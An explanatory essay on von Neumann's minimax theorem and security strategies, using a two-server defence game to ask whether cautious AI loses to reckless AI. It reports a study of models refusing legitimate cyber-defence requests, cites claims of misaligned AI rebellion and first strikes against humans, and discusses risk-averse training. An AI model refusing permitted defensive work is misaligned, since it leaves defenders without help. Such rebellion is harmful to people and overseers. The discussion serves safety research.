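# Minimax security strategies: when cautious play is also optimal play

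## Zero-sum games and three kinds of caution

In game theory, a security strategy is a way of playing that makes a player's worst case as good as possible. A player who uses one assumes the opponent will do whatever hurts the player most, instead of trying to guess what the opponent will do. The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann's work in the 1920s.

The question of when cautious play is also optimal matters for AI safety because a careful AI system may have to compete with one that maximizes without restraint. A system that avoids drastic actions and does not gamble with things people value seems bound to lose such a contest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that even designers who succeed in aligning an AI with their aims have no guarantee that it will stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete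 with powerful misaligned systems (systems with goals that their makers did not intend). The paper also argues that an arms race or market competition could encourage programmers to loosen restraints. Both claims make most sense if restraint is a handicap, so that in a hard enough contest the careful side must either give it up or lose.

A small version of the problem already exists in computer security. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied how safety-trained language models respond to people defending a network, using 2,390 real examples from a US collegiate cyber-defence competition. The models refused legitimate requests that contained security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused most often where help mattered most, rejecting 43.8% of requests for hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of requests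 for analysing malware. These figures don't measure how often a refusal led to a compromised network. A human defender can rephrase a refused request, but the paper points out that an autonomous defensive agent cannot.

A theorem appears to answer the worry. In 1928 von Neumann proved that in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the most a player can guarantee itself equals the least its opponent can hold it to. A player that prepares for the worst therefore gets as much as anyone could against an opponent who plays as well as possible, and the opponent gains nothing extra by being unrestrained. Schmid (2021) notes in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that it follows that in a game with two sides, such as white and black in chess, a player who takes each side in turn and plays optimally cannot lose on average against anyone. If conflicts between AI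 systems were two-player zero-sum games, and if "careful" meant the same thing in the worry as in the theorem, a careful AI would have little to fear from a reckless one.

### The two-server game

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that player, counting everything the player cares about.

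A defender has two servers, A and B, and can protect only one. An attacker hits one of them without seeing which is protected. The defender loses 3 if the attacker hits A when it is unprotected, 1 if the attacker hits B when it is unprotected, and nothing if the attacker hits the protected server. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses, so a table of the defender's payoffs also gives the attacker's, with the signs reversed.

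| | Attacker hits A | Attacker hits B |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender protects A** | 0 | −1 |
| **Defender protects B** | −3 | 0 |

It makes no difference whether the two players' payoffs add up to zero or to some other fixed number. Adding 3 to each of the defender's payoffs in a zero-sum game makes the total 3, but doesn't change how either player's options compare. This is why Schmid treats constant-sum games, where the total is fixed, as zero-sum games with the payoffs shifted.

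A pure strategy picks one action with certainty. A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the defender always protects A, the attacker's best response is to hit B and get a payoff of 1. But if the attacker always hits B, the defender's best response is to protect B. The attacker then does best to hit A, and the defender does best to protect A again. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. This game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, because one player can always do better by switching.

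A player can avoid the chase by looking only at what each strategy guarantees. Schmid gives the example of a chess player choosing between two moves. One wins a pawn whatever the reply. The other wins a rook against almost every reply but loses a queen to one. Someone who reasons from the worst case takes the pawn. In the two-server game, protecting A guarantees the defender a payoff no worse than −1, while protecting B guarantees only −3, so protecting A is the cautious pure strategy. The defender may be protecting whichever server the attacker hits, so neither of the attacker's pure strategies guarantees it more than 0.

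With pure strategies, the defender can guarantee a loss of at most 1, while the attacker can guarantee only a gain of at least 0. The lecture notes *Strictly Competitive Games*, which cover only pure strategies, prove that a zero-sum game has an equilibrium exactly when the two players' guarantees are equal. Here they differ, so the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium and the chase never ends.

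The defender can narrow the gap with a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose it protects A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. If the attacker hits A, the defender loses 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 on average. If the attacker hits B, the average loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The attacker can mix too, but no weighted average of 0.9 and 0.7 exceeds 0.9. The defender is thus guaranteed an expected payoff of at least −0.9, a little better than the −1 it gets by always protecting A. Not every mixture helps. If the defender tosses a fair coin, A is open half the time and the guarantee drops to −1.5.

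The highest expected payoff that a player can guarantee, whatever the opponent does, is the player's security level. A strategy that guarantees it is a security strategy, also known as a maximin strategy. In symbols, write p for the player's mixed strategy, q for the opponent's, and u(p, q) for the player's expected payoff. The security level is then

max over p of ( min over q of u(p, q) ).

The player chooses p, and the minimum inside the brackets is the player's payoff when the opponent responds with the most damaging q for that p. Protecting A seven times in ten is close to the defender's security strategy, but a slightly different mixture guarantees a higher payoff.

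### Three things that go by the name of caution

The security level is a guarantee about average payoff, so a strategy can be cautious in the technical sense without looking cautious. A defender who always protects A never loses more than 1. A defender who protects A with probability 0.7 leaves the more valuable server open three days in ten, and loses 3 if it is hit on one of those days. The mixture is safer when judged by guaranteed expected payoff, though most people would call it bolder. The everyday word "caution" covers several different things, and confusing them quickly leads the argument about careful AI astray.

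Worst-case play means choosing the strategy with the best guaranteed expected payoff. It is based on an assumption about the opponent, and it doesn't change the player's goals or rule out any actions. It isn't timid either. Schmid helped build DeepStack, a program designed to approximate optimal play in this sense, which became the first to beat professional players at no-limit Texas hold'em poker. A maximizer, a player that always plays a best response for its own payoff and without restraint, can have selfish reasons to play a security strategy against an equally good opponent.

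Risk aversion is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average or a somewhat higher one. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AI systems to have this preference about resources such as money and computing power, so that a system would take a sure $40 over a 50% chance of $100, even though the gamble is worth $50 on average. The hope is that a misaligned system with this preference would settle for a modest payment it was likely to receive rather than attempt a rebellion that was less likely to succeed. This preference doesn't depend on having an opponent. The system prefers the $40 because each extra dollar matters less to it than the one before, which would be just as true if a coin toss decided the outcome. In the two-server game, risk aversion would change the entries in the table. If they were sums of money, a risk-averse defender would count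 the loss of 3 as more than three times as bad as the loss of 1, and would have to adjust the entries before working out any guarantee.

Then there is restraint about actions. A system may refuse to do certain things, as the models in the cyber-defence study did, or it may pay a price for doing them. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose the second arrangement. Their agent maximizes

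U = u − μR,

where u rewards progress on its task (filtering spam, say), R measures how far the agent changes the world compared with a world in which it never came on, and μ sets how heavily that change counts. They put a ceiling on u and none on R, so that the agent cannot justify a huge impact by a huge success. Saying what R should measure is hard, since any action at all has effects that spread indefinitely; a later review, *Low impact agency* (2023), concludes that researchers face serious difficulties even in defining low impact, let alone building it in.

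The minimax theorem covers only worst-case play, not risk aversion or holding back. If the defender is forbidden to protect A, for instance, its security level falls to −3, because it can only protect B. An impact penalty leaves the action available but reduces the defender's payoff for taking it. The attacker does not gain what the defender loses, so their payoffs no longer cancel. The theorem therefore does not answer the worry as people usually hold it. A model that declines to help harden a server removes a row from its user's payoff table, which can lower the user's security level, rather than playing a security strategy in the user's game.

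### What the theorem needs

Even when caution means planning for the worst case, cautious play is also optimal only under certain conditions, which the two-server game meets by construction but real conflicts may not.

The player must be able to randomize in private. The attacker may know the odds, but it must not learn the result of the draw. If it does, it hits whichever server is open, and a defender who protects A with probability 0.7 loses 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 on average, compared with 1 from always protecting A.

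Every figure above is an average, and an average is a good guide to choice only if the payoffs already reflect how each player feels about gambles. Payoffs measured in dollars, servers or territory often don't reflect this.

The table must also include every action available to each side. A guarantee computed over two ways of attacking does not hold against an attacker who has a third, such as stealing an administrator's password. A defender whose designers have ruled out some of its options can secure only the best guarantee that the remaining options allow.

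A player must be competent enough to find its security strategy and carry it out, which is hard in a game much larger than this one. The opponent's competence also matters, though less obviously. If an incompetent attacker always hits B, the defender could protect B and lose nothing. By protecting A with probability 0.7 instead, the defender keeps its guarantee but loses 0.7 on average.

The players' interests must be exactly opposed. It is not enough that any outcome better for one is worse for the other. *Strictly Competitive Games* includes a game with that property in which three of the outcomes pay (6, 0), (4, 3) and (5, 2), with the row player's payoff listed first. A coin toss between (6, 0) and (4, 3) is worth 5 to the row player, the same as (5, 2), but it is worth 1.5 to the column player, who would get 2 from (5, 2). Replacing the toss with (5, 2) therefore raises the column player's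 expected payoff without lowering the row player's, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. Real adversaries often have much more in common than this. Rendall and colleagues describe a standoff between humans and a powerful AI in which each side might have reason to strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate.

Finally, there must be two players. Schmid explains that with three or more, security strategies and Nash equilibria no longer coincide, equilibria become harder to compute, and a player who plays its part of an equilibrium loses the guarantee that made the strategy appealing.

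## Why worst-case play is optimal in two-player zero-sum games

### Solving the two-server game

When the defender protects A with probability 0.7, attacks on A still do more damage on average than attacks on B, so the defender should protect A slightly more often. Write p for the probability of protecting A. An attack on A then costs the defender 3(1 − p) on average, and an attack on B costs p. The attacker will go for whichever is larger. Raising p makes attacks on A less costly and attacks on B more costly, so the larger cost is as small as possible when the two are equal:

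3(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 3/4.

The defender now loses 3/4 on average, whichever server the attacker hits. At any other p, the defender loses more than 3/4 on average against one of the attacks. The defender's security level is therefore −3/4, compared with the −1 it can guarantee without randomizing.

The attacker can make the same kind of calculation. Suppose it hits A with probability q. If the defender protects A, the attacker gains 1 − q on average, because it gains only when it hits B. If the defender protects B, the attacker gains 3q on average. These are equal when q = 1/4, and the attacker then gains 3/4 on average whatever the defender does. So the two players' guarantees, which differ under pure strategies, are both 3/4 when the players can randomize.

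The attacker mostly hits the less valuable server because each side's probabilities make the other side indifferent between its options. If the loss from A were 9 instead of 3, then by the same equations the defender would protect A nine times in ten and the attacker would hit it only one time in ten. If the attacker hit A more often than that, the defender would do better by protecting A all the time.

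### The theorem and its proof

The two guarantees meet in the same way in every two-player zero-sum game where each side has finitely many actions. Let u(p, q) again be a player's expected payoff when it plays the mixed strategy p and its opponent plays q. Von Neumann's theorem is that

max over p of ( min over q of u(p, q) ) = min over q of ( max over p of u(p, q) ).

The left side is the player's security level, and the right side is the lowest payoff the opponent can hold the player to. Their shared value is the value of the game, which is −3/4 for the defender in the two-server game.

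Holzman (2023), in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, explains the two sides as two orders of play. On the left, the player commits to a mixture and the opponent responds, while on the right, the opponent commits first. With pure strategies it is better to respond, since a defender who commits first loses 1 and one who responds loses nothing. When both players can randomize, responding no longer gives an advantage.

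One half of the theorem is easy, and Baez, in *Game Theory (Part 17)*, proves it in a few lines. Take any strategy p′ for the player and any strategy q′ for the opponent. The payoff u(p′, q′) is at least the worst that p′ can earn and at most the best that anyone can earn against q′:

min over q of u(p′, q) ≤ u(p′, q′) ≤ max over p of u(p, q′).

Since this holds for every p′ and q′, the largest number on the left cannot exceed the smallest number on the right, so a player's guarantee is never greater than the limit its opponent can impose. This is true for any table of numbers, with or without mixing.

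The other half is the surprising part, because it rules out a gap. The quickest proof starts from the fact that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, which the mathematician John Nash proved in 1950. Call the equilibrium strategies p\* and q\*. Neither player can gain by switching, so for all p and q

u(p, q\*) ≤ u(p\*, q\*) ≤ u(p\*, q).

The left inequality holds because the player cannot raise its payoff by leaving p\*. The right one holds because the opponent's payoff is −u, and the opponent cannot raise it by leaving q\*. Only this second step uses the zero-sum assumption. In a game where the opponent has other aims, switching could hurt the player even if it did not benefit the opponent.

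By the left inequality, q\* holds the player to at most u(p\*, q\*), so the right side of von Neumann's equation is at most u(p\*, q\*). By the right inequality, p\* guarantees the player at least u(p\*, q\*), so the left side is at least u(p\*, q\*). We already proved the easy half of the theorem, that the left side cannot exceed the right, so both sides equal u(p\*, q\*), which completes the proof.

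The minimax theorem can be proved without Nash's theorem or any other theorem about equilibria. Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, recommends a half-page proof by Lynn Loomis, which uses induction on the number of actions. If each player has only one action, there is nothing to prove. For a larger game, we assume that the theorem holds for all smaller games.

Let m be the player's security level, achieved by the strategy p\*, and let M be the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold the player, achieved by q\*. Then m ≤ M. If all the player's actions earn exactly M against q\*, and all the opponent's actions leave the player with exactly m against p\*, then the player's payoff u(p\*, q\*) equals both M and m, so m = M.

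Otherwise, at least one action breaks the pattern. Suppose it is one of the player's actions, k, which earns less than M against q\*. (If it is one of the opponent's, the same argument works with the roles exchanged.) Removing k leaves a smaller game, which by assumption has a value, w. Anything the player can guarantee without k is still guaranteed when k is available, so w ≤ m.

Now suppose w were less than M. The opponent could then improve on q\* by playing it most of the time and occasionally playing the strategy that holds the player to w in the smaller game. Each of the player's actions other than k would earn less than M on average. Action k would also earn less than M if the opponent departed from q\* rarely enough, because k earns strictly less than M against q\*. The opponent would then hold the player below M, which contradicts the definition of M. So w is at least M, and since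 w ≤ m ≤ M, all three numbers are equal.

For actually finding a security strategy, the useful version is a linear program, a problem of maximizing a weighted sum under constraints that are themselves weighted sums. The defender looks for the largest v that satisfies

−3(1 − p) ≥ v and −p ≥ v,

with p between 0 and 1. There is one such constraint for each of the opponent's actions. The attacker's problem is the "dual" of this one, a second linear program built from the same numbers, and a central theorem of the field is that the two have the same best value whenever both have solutions. As von Stengel explains, the minimax theorem follows directly. Standard software can therefore solve quite large games, as long as someone can write out the table.

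### A result that Borel doubted

The theorem was far from obvious at the time. The French mathematician Émile Borel had asked much the same question a few years before von Neumann and expected the answer to be no, as Kjeldsen (2001) recounts in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*. Borel studied symmetric games, where both players have the same options, and looked for a mixture that would keep a player from losing on average whatever the other did. In 1921 he found that such a mixture always exists when each player has three pure strategies, and by 1923 he had shown the same for five. He still thought it would fail for larger numbers of strategies, but by 1926 he had left the question open. Von Neumann presented a general proof in Göttingen that December and published it in 1928.

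Borel also wrote about the advantage of being the better psychologist. The historian Luca Dell'Aglio, whom Kjeldsen discusses, thinks this is why Borel doubted the result. Kjeldsen is not convinced, since Borel, like von Neumann, was looking for a strategy that would be safe even if the opponent discovered it. The theorem implies a limit on how much psychology can help. If the defender protects A at random three times in four, even an attacker who understands the defender's habits perfectly can gain no more than 3/4 on average.

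Von Neumann's original proof was long and difficult, but others found simpler ones. Jean Ville published the first purely algebraic proof in 1938. The economist Oskar Morgenstern came across it by chance in a library and showed it to von Neumann, and the two used a similar approach in their book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). The link with linear programming dates from October 1947, when George Dantzig described early ideas on the subject to von Neumann, who responded with a lecture on duality. Von Neumann conjectured that duality and the minimax theorem were equivalent. Dantzig published the usual derivation of duality from minimax in 1951. Von Stengel shows that this derivation has a gap and repairs it. The gap doesn't affect the derivation of minimax from duality, which is the direction that matters here.

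In a 1953 dispute about priority, von Neumann credited Borel with introducing mixed strategies but insisted that without the minimax theorem "there could be no theory of games on these bases". His point is fair because, without the theorem, the payoff a player can guarantee could be well below the payoff the opponent can hold them to, and there would be no general reason to think that maximizing the guaranteed payoff was good play.

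### Equilibrium strategies and security strategies coincide

The proof from Nash equilibrium also shows that p\* guarantees the player at least the value of the game and that q\* prevents the player from getting more. Every equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game is therefore a security strategy.

Baez proves the reverse in *Game Theory (Part 18)*. If each player independently chooses a security strategy, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The player's strategy guarantees at least the value v, and the opponent's strategy holds the player to at most v, so the payoff is exactly v. The player cannot get more by switching, because the opponent's strategy still limits the payoff to v, and the opponent cannot reduce the payoff by switching, because the player's strategy still guarantees v.

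This means that when a two-player zero-sum game has several equilibria, the players don't need to agree on which one to play. If p₁ with q₁ and p₂ with q₂ are both equilibria, then all four strategies are security strategies, so p₁ with q₂ is also an equilibrium and has the same payoff. Game theorists call such equilibria interchangeable. Equilibria in other games may not be. For example, when two drivers meet on a narrow road, both keeping left is an equilibrium and so is both keeping right, but they crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

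One of von Stengel's examples has many equilibria. The row player's payoffs are 1, 2 and 0 in the top row, and 1, 0 and 2 in the bottom row. The column player can always choose the left column, toss a coin between the other two, or play all three equally often, and each gives the row player an expected payoff of 1. The row player does not need to know which of these strategies the column player is using, because choosing each row half the time guarantees an expected payoff of 1 against all of them.

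### What it means to lose nothing

It is true in a precise sense that a player loses nothing by being cautious against a maximizer, but this claim is easy to overinterpret.

Suppose first that the attacker knows the defender's probabilities and plays a best response. Each defensive strategy then earns exactly its own guarantee.

| Probability of protecting A | Attacker's best response | Defender's expected payoff |
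|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Hit A | −1.5 |
| 0.7 | Hit A | −0.9 |
| 3/4 | Either | −0.75 |
| 0.9 | Hit B | −0.9 |
| 1 | Hit B | −1 |

An opponent who knows the player's mixed strategy and maximizes their own payoff always brings about the player's worst case. The worst-case assumption is therefore an accurate prediction, and the security strategy is optimal by definition.

Now suppose that the attacker plays its own security strategy whatever the defender does, hitting A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4. A defender who always protects A has an expected loss of 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, and one who always protects B has an expected loss of 1/4 × 3 = 3/4. Every mixture of the two gives the same expected loss. The defender's security strategy is therefore optimal against this attacker, though every other strategy does equally well.

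So no strategy earns more than −3/4 against an attacker who maximizes its own payoff, though others may earn as much if the attacker's strategy stays fixed. A defender who always protects B, for example, loses only 3/4 on average if the attacker doesn't notice. If the attacker does notice, it will hit A every time and the average loss will rise to 3.

A security strategy is also optimal only compared with the defender's other strategies in the same game. Even with optimal play, the defender still loses 3/4 on average because the game favours the attacker. The theorem does not imply that a security strategy earns the most against an opponent who makes mistakes.

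### Announcing the odds and hiding the draw

In Holzman's account of the theorem, the opponent knows the player's mixture "but not its realization", and von Stengel assumes the same. This assumption has two opposing consequences for secrecy.

The defender can safely publish its probabilities. If it announced that it would protect A with probability 3/4 every day from now on, the attacker could not use the information, because both attacks would still be worth 3/4 to the attacker. Most plans become worse when the enemy learns them, but a security strategy already allows for an enemy who knows it, and in a zero-sum game the defender gives up nothing by planning this way.

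The result of each draw must stay secret until the attacker has chosen. If it always leaks, the mixture is worse than protecting A every time.

Partial leaks are more interesting. Suppose that the attacker learns the draw in a fraction r of cases, and the defender cannot tell which. The mixture then costs 3/4 when the draw stays secret and 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 = 3/2 when it leaks, for an average of

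3/4 × (1 − r) + 3/2 × r = 3/4 × (1 + r).

Always protecting A gives a loss of 1 regardless of r, since there is no draw to leak. The mixture is better as long as r is below one third. Above that, the defender should protect A every time, and no intermediate mixture does better than both. Randomizing therefore helps only a player who can keep the draw reasonably private. If the attacker can predict the defender's random-number generator, the draw is effectively public.

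### A game with no value

The theorem covers games with finitely many actions, and von Neumann's more general version also covers certain infinite games. *Zero-sum games with charges (2016)* credits the statistician Abraham Wald with showing in 1945 that some infinite games have no value.

In the standard example, each of two players privately names a positive whole number, and the larger number wins. Holzman gives ties to the first player, counts a win for that player as 1 and a loss as 0, and asks what each side can guarantee.

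The first player cannot guarantee any positive chance of winning. Suppose it names 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. An opponent who names 11 loses only if the first player names 11 or more, which happens about once in a thousand games. Putting more weight on large numbers doesn't help. The probabilities must add up to 1, so there is always a number the mixture almost never reaches, and the opponent can name it. The first player's security level is therefore 0. The same reasoning applies to the opponent's mixtures, so the opponent cannot hold the first player's expected payoff below 1. Holzman points out that the gap between 0 and 1 is the largest possible.

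Every strategy the first player could adopt here, including naming 1 every time, has the same guarantee of 0. They are all security strategies, so worst-case reasoning can't help choose among them.

Capping the numbers gives the game a value again. If nobody may name a number above a million, the first player can name a million and win every time, because the first player wins ties. The tie rule, which makes no difference in the unlimited game, decides the winner here, so if ties went to the opponent, the opponent could win every time by naming a million.

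Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021), in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax*, show that this kind of escalation is the only way the minimax equation can fail in games where every outcome is a win or a loss. Holzman proves a stronger version. The minimax equation holds in a win-lose game and in all the smaller games formed by removing some of its actions exactly when none of them is the larger number game under another description. So having infinitely many actions is a problem only when each side can always outbid whatever the other has settled on. Players with finite budgets cannot do that, so this limit on the theorem probably matters less in practice than the others.

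### From the theorem to advice

Game theorists can prove that a strategy has the best guarantee, but they have disagreed since the 1950s about whether a sensible player should use it.

In *Theory of the Reluctant Duelist* (1956), Daniel Ellsberg complained that security strategies are often too cautious. In Ellsberg's view, they suit only a player who has been pushed into a contest and just wants to get out with the smallest possible loss. A player who hopes to win something has reason to think about what the opponent will actually do.

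The two-server game partly supports the complaint. If the defender expects the attacker to hit A with probability 1/4, all the defender's strategies are equally good, and it has no reason to prefer the 3/4 mixture. If it expects anything else, some pure strategy is at least as good as the mixture and usually better. The reason to mix must therefore be that the attacker might learn the defender's strategy and adapt, but in a single encounter the attacker often has no way to learn it.

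A good reply starts from the opponent's rationality instead of the player's fear. Suppose the defender believes that, whatever it does, the attacker will have accurate beliefs about its own payoff and will not pass up an option it believes is better. The attacker has a strategy that guarantees it 3/4. If the defender were losing less than 3/4, the attacker would know it could gain more and would already have switched. So the defender cannot expect to lose less than 3/4, whatever it plays. Its security strategy ensures that it will not lose more, so that strategy is at least as good as any other.

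This argument does not rely on pessimism, and it would persuade a player who cared only about winning. Its conclusion is modest, because another strategy would do just as well if the defender could be sure of losing exactly 3/4 with it. It also relies on a strong premise, that the attacker's beliefs are accurate *whatever the defender does*, even if the defender privately changes its mind at the last moment. This premise is more believable in a long contest, where the attacker can observe results and adjust, than in a single encounter between strangers. Ellsberg's complaint still applies when the defender has good evidence that the attacker's beliefs are wrong.

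Rothe argues that worst-case play can still be the rational response to an irrational opponent, but only if the player dislikes uncertainty and has neither a theory nor any regularity in past behaviour from which to predict the opponent. A player who is unsure whether the opponent is rational should then judge each strategy partly by what it would earn against a rational opponent and partly by its worst case.

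### Games that unfold over time

A different doubt, which applies even when both players are fully rational, concerns games played as a sequence of moves. Von Neumann treated a strategy in such a game as a complete plan covering every situation that might arise, so each player in effect makes one choice before play begins, and the theorem applies to that choice. Aumann and Maschler (1972), in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, accept that minimax play is satisfactory when players actually make a single choice, but present examples that they believe "cast doubt" on it when a game unfolds move by move.

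Ponssard's *Behavioral Strategies in Zero Sum Games in Extensive Form* (1974) restates the problem with a small poker game. The first player is dealt a high or low card with equal probability and looks at it. This player can then drop out, which ends the game with no payment, or raise. There are two sizes of raise, but only the larger matters here. After a raise, the second player can drop and pay 1, or call, which loses 3 if the card is high and wins 2 if it is low.

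In the solution, the first player always raises with a high card and bluffs with a low card two times in three. After a raise, the second player drops two times in three and calls otherwise. With these strategies the second player loses 5/6 per game on average, and neither player can improve on that.

Once the first player raises, the second player can guarantee losing no more than 1 by dropping. If it instead follows its optimal plan and the first player raises only with high cards, it will lose 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3 = 5/3 on average. The security strategy therefore doesn't give the best guarantee from this point in the game, and a player who wanted that guarantee would drop.

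Two years later, Morton Davis wrote in the same journal that Aumann and Maschler were questioning matters "that had long been considered settled" (*Some Further Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, 1974).

In Ponssard's game, a second player who always drops after a raise is being as cautious as possible each time it has to act. But a first player who knows this will raise with every card, and the second player will lose 1 in every game instead of 5/6. The second player can make bluffing unprofitable by sticking to a plan that sometimes calls, even though calling looks reckless after a raise and dropping would be safer. Worst-case reasoning is optimal when a player applies it once, to whole plans, but a player who applies it again at every step can end up with a worse guarantee than the one it started with.

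An optimal plan can also include bad moves in positions that optimal play never reaches. *E-Bayesian Solutions of Zero-Sum Games in Extensive Form* (Ponssard, 1974) gives an example in which the first player can end the game at 0 or hand the move to the second player, who then chooses between losing 1 and winning 1. The second player should choose to win, but a plan that chooses the loss up to half the time is still optimal, because the first player gains nothing on average by handing over the move.

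Ponssard notes that these conflicts between the overall plan and the choice at each move do not arise in games with perfect information, such as chess, where both players can see everything that has happened so far. A player in such a game can look for the best guarantee at each move and still follow an optimal plan for the whole game.

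## Risk aversion and the units in which payoffs are counted

A conflict can be zero-sum in money or territory without being zero-sum in the sense von Neumann's theorem requires. The theorem is about expected payoffs, so the payoffs have to be utilities, meaning numbers assigned so that the player always prefers the gamble with the higher average. Dollars usually lack this property, because an extra dollar matters more to a company near bankruptcy than to a rich one.

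Suppose two companies compete for a fixed budget of $100 million, and each company's utility is the square root of the millions it gets. A coin toss for the whole budget gives each an expected utility of 5, half the square root of 100. An even split gives each the square root of 50, about 7.1. Both companies prefer the split to the coin toss, and such a shared preference is impossible in a zero-sum game. Any two risk-averse sides dividing a fixed sum would both rather receive the average result of a gamble for certain than take the gamble.

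The online essay *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* argues that the phrase misleads people because it suggests a transfer of resources, as in theft or an election, and so leads them to use minimax reasoning where it doesn't apply. A comment below the essay recommends specifying which resource is zero-sum. For example, politics may be zero-sum *in political power*, since the number of seats is fixed, but some ways of filling the seats leave everyone better off than other ways do.

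### Winning and losing

If a contest can end only in a win or a loss, risk attitude changes nothing. Let W be a player's utility from winning and L its utility from losing. A strategy that wins with probability x has an expected utility of

L + x(W − L).

Since W is greater than L, a larger x is always better. A timid player and a reckless one with the same options will therefore choose the same strategy, the one with the best guaranteed chance of winning. The opponent wins with probability 1 − x, so the players' interests are exactly opposed even if one cares far more about the result.

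This no longer holds once there is a third outcome. Suppose a chess player values a draw at 0.7, on a scale where a loss is 0 and a win is 1. The game is then zero-sum only if the opponent values a draw at 0.3. If both value it at 0.7, both prefer a draw to an even chance of winning or losing, and they have a reason to agree to one early. Real conflicts nearly always have more than two outcomes, because both sides care about their losses as well as who wins.

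### A hundred units to divide

Risk attitude can also change which strategy a player should choose. In this example, a cautious player and a rival divide 100 units of a resource. The table gives the cautious player's share, and the rival gets the rest.

| | Rival plays left | Rival plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **First action** | 100 | 0 |
| **Second action** | 0 | 36 |

A risk-neutral player, one that cares only about the average number of units, uses the first action with probability p. It averages 100p units if the rival plays left and 36(1 − p) if the rival plays right. The two averages are equal at p = 9/34, a little over a quarter, where the player averages about 26.5 units whatever the rival does.

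If the player's utility is the square root of its units, 100 units are worth 10 and 36 units are worth 6. The two averages become 10p and 6(1 − p), which are equal at p = 3/8. This mixture guarantees an expected utility of 3.75, more than any other mixture does. The risk-neutral mixture would guarantee only about 2.65.

Oddly, the risk-averse player uses the all-or-nothing first action more often. Taking square roots shrinks the 100 much more than the 36, so the player needs more of the first action to be equally protected against both of the rival's moves.

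But the two moves are no longer equally good for the rival when payoffs are counted in units. Against the 3/8 mixture, playing left concedes 37.5 units on average and playing right concedes 22.5. A rival that maximizes its own resources plays right, so the cautious side averages about 4 units fewer than a risk-neutral player could have guaranteed.

Whether this is a loss depends on whose utility counts. If the player is an agent working for a risk-neutral principal, such as a company that only wants to win the most units over many contests, the principal is about 4 units worse off per contest. If the units are a hospital's power supply and the principal is much worse off with nothing, the agent was right and the average number of units is a poor measure.

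Measured by its own utility, the cautious player loses nothing against a rival that is trying to hurt it, but it may be missing an opportunity against a rival that only wants units. If it could announce that it would use the first action 27% of the time, the rival would still play right, because that concedes 26.3 units instead of 27. The cautious player's expected utility would then be 0.73 × 6 = 4.38, which is better than 3.75. This opportunity, which doesn't exist in a zero-sum game, arises because the rival counts units rather than the player's utility, so its best response isn't always the worst one for the player.

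### Judging a strategy by its worst outcome

In the two-server game, the ordinary defender protects A with probability 0.75 and loses 0.75 on average. By the calculation in the previous section, a more cautious defender who thinks losing 3 is nine times as bad as losing 1 protects A with probability 0.9. An attacker who counts the losses at face value will respond by hitting B, and the defender will lose 0.9 on average. The worse the large loss seems to the defender, the closer its probability of protecting A gets to 1.

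An agent at the extreme of risk aversion ignores probabilities and judges each strategy by its worst possible outcome. Any mixture risks a loss of 3, even if it leaves A unprotected only one day in a million, so this agent refuses to randomize. It protects A every time, the attacker hits B every time, and the agent takes a sure loss of 1 instead of an expected loss of 3/4.

The attacker gains a third more than it could against a security strategy. The theorem does not apply to the agent, because the proof relies on mixtures and the agent values every mixture at its worst result.

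### Which changes of payoff do no harm

Adding the same number to all of a player's payoffs doesn't change either player's optimal strategies, as with constant-sum games, and neither does multiplying them all by the same positive number. If the attacker in the two-server game gained ten times what the defender lost, the payoffs would no longer add up to a constant, but both players would use the same mixtures as before. *Strictly Competitive Games* points out that doubling one player's payoffs doubles what that player can guarantee and doesn't change the other's guarantee. The two guarantees are then no longer negatives of each other, but the same strategies still achieve them.

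The economist Robert Aumann described the games that differ from zero-sum games only in the units in which payoffs are counted. In 1987 he defined a strictly competitive game as one in which any change that one player prefers is worse for the other, whether the choice is between single outcomes or gambles. He stated without proof that every such game is zero-sum with suitable utilities. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou knew of no proof in the literature and gave two in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*. They show that one player's payoff must equal a constant minus a positive multiple of the other's.

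In outline, one proof first shifts and stretches the first player's payoffs and the second player's losses so that both run from 0 to 1. Because the game is strictly competitive, the 1s in the two tables fall in the same cells, as do the 0s. Now suppose the tables differ, and take the cell where they differ most. If the players gradually shift their probabilities from a 0-cell to a 1-cell, at some point their mixture is worth exactly as much to the first player as the cell with the largest difference. The second player must then also be indifferent between the mixture and that cell, so the tables differ by the same amount on both. But the difference on the mixture is a weighted average of the differences in single cells, and some of the weight falls on the 1-cell, where the tables agree. The average is therefore smaller than the largest difference, which is a contradiction, so the tables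 are identical.

In *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024) extend the result beyond games with finitely many actions. They also warn that a game in which the players disagree about every pair of single outcomes may stop being adversarial once they can use mixed strategies. The coin toss between (6, 0) and (4, 3) in the first section is one example, and dividing a fixed sum between risk-averse players is another.

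Part of the theorem also holds for a broader class of games. In 1978 the economists Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial called two games strategically equivalent if each player ranks its own strategies the same way in both, whatever the other player does. Adding a bonus to a player's payoff that depends only on the *other* player's action also preserves this equivalence, because the player can't influence the bonus and its best responses stay the same. A game is strategically zero-sum if changes like these can turn it into a zero-sum game.

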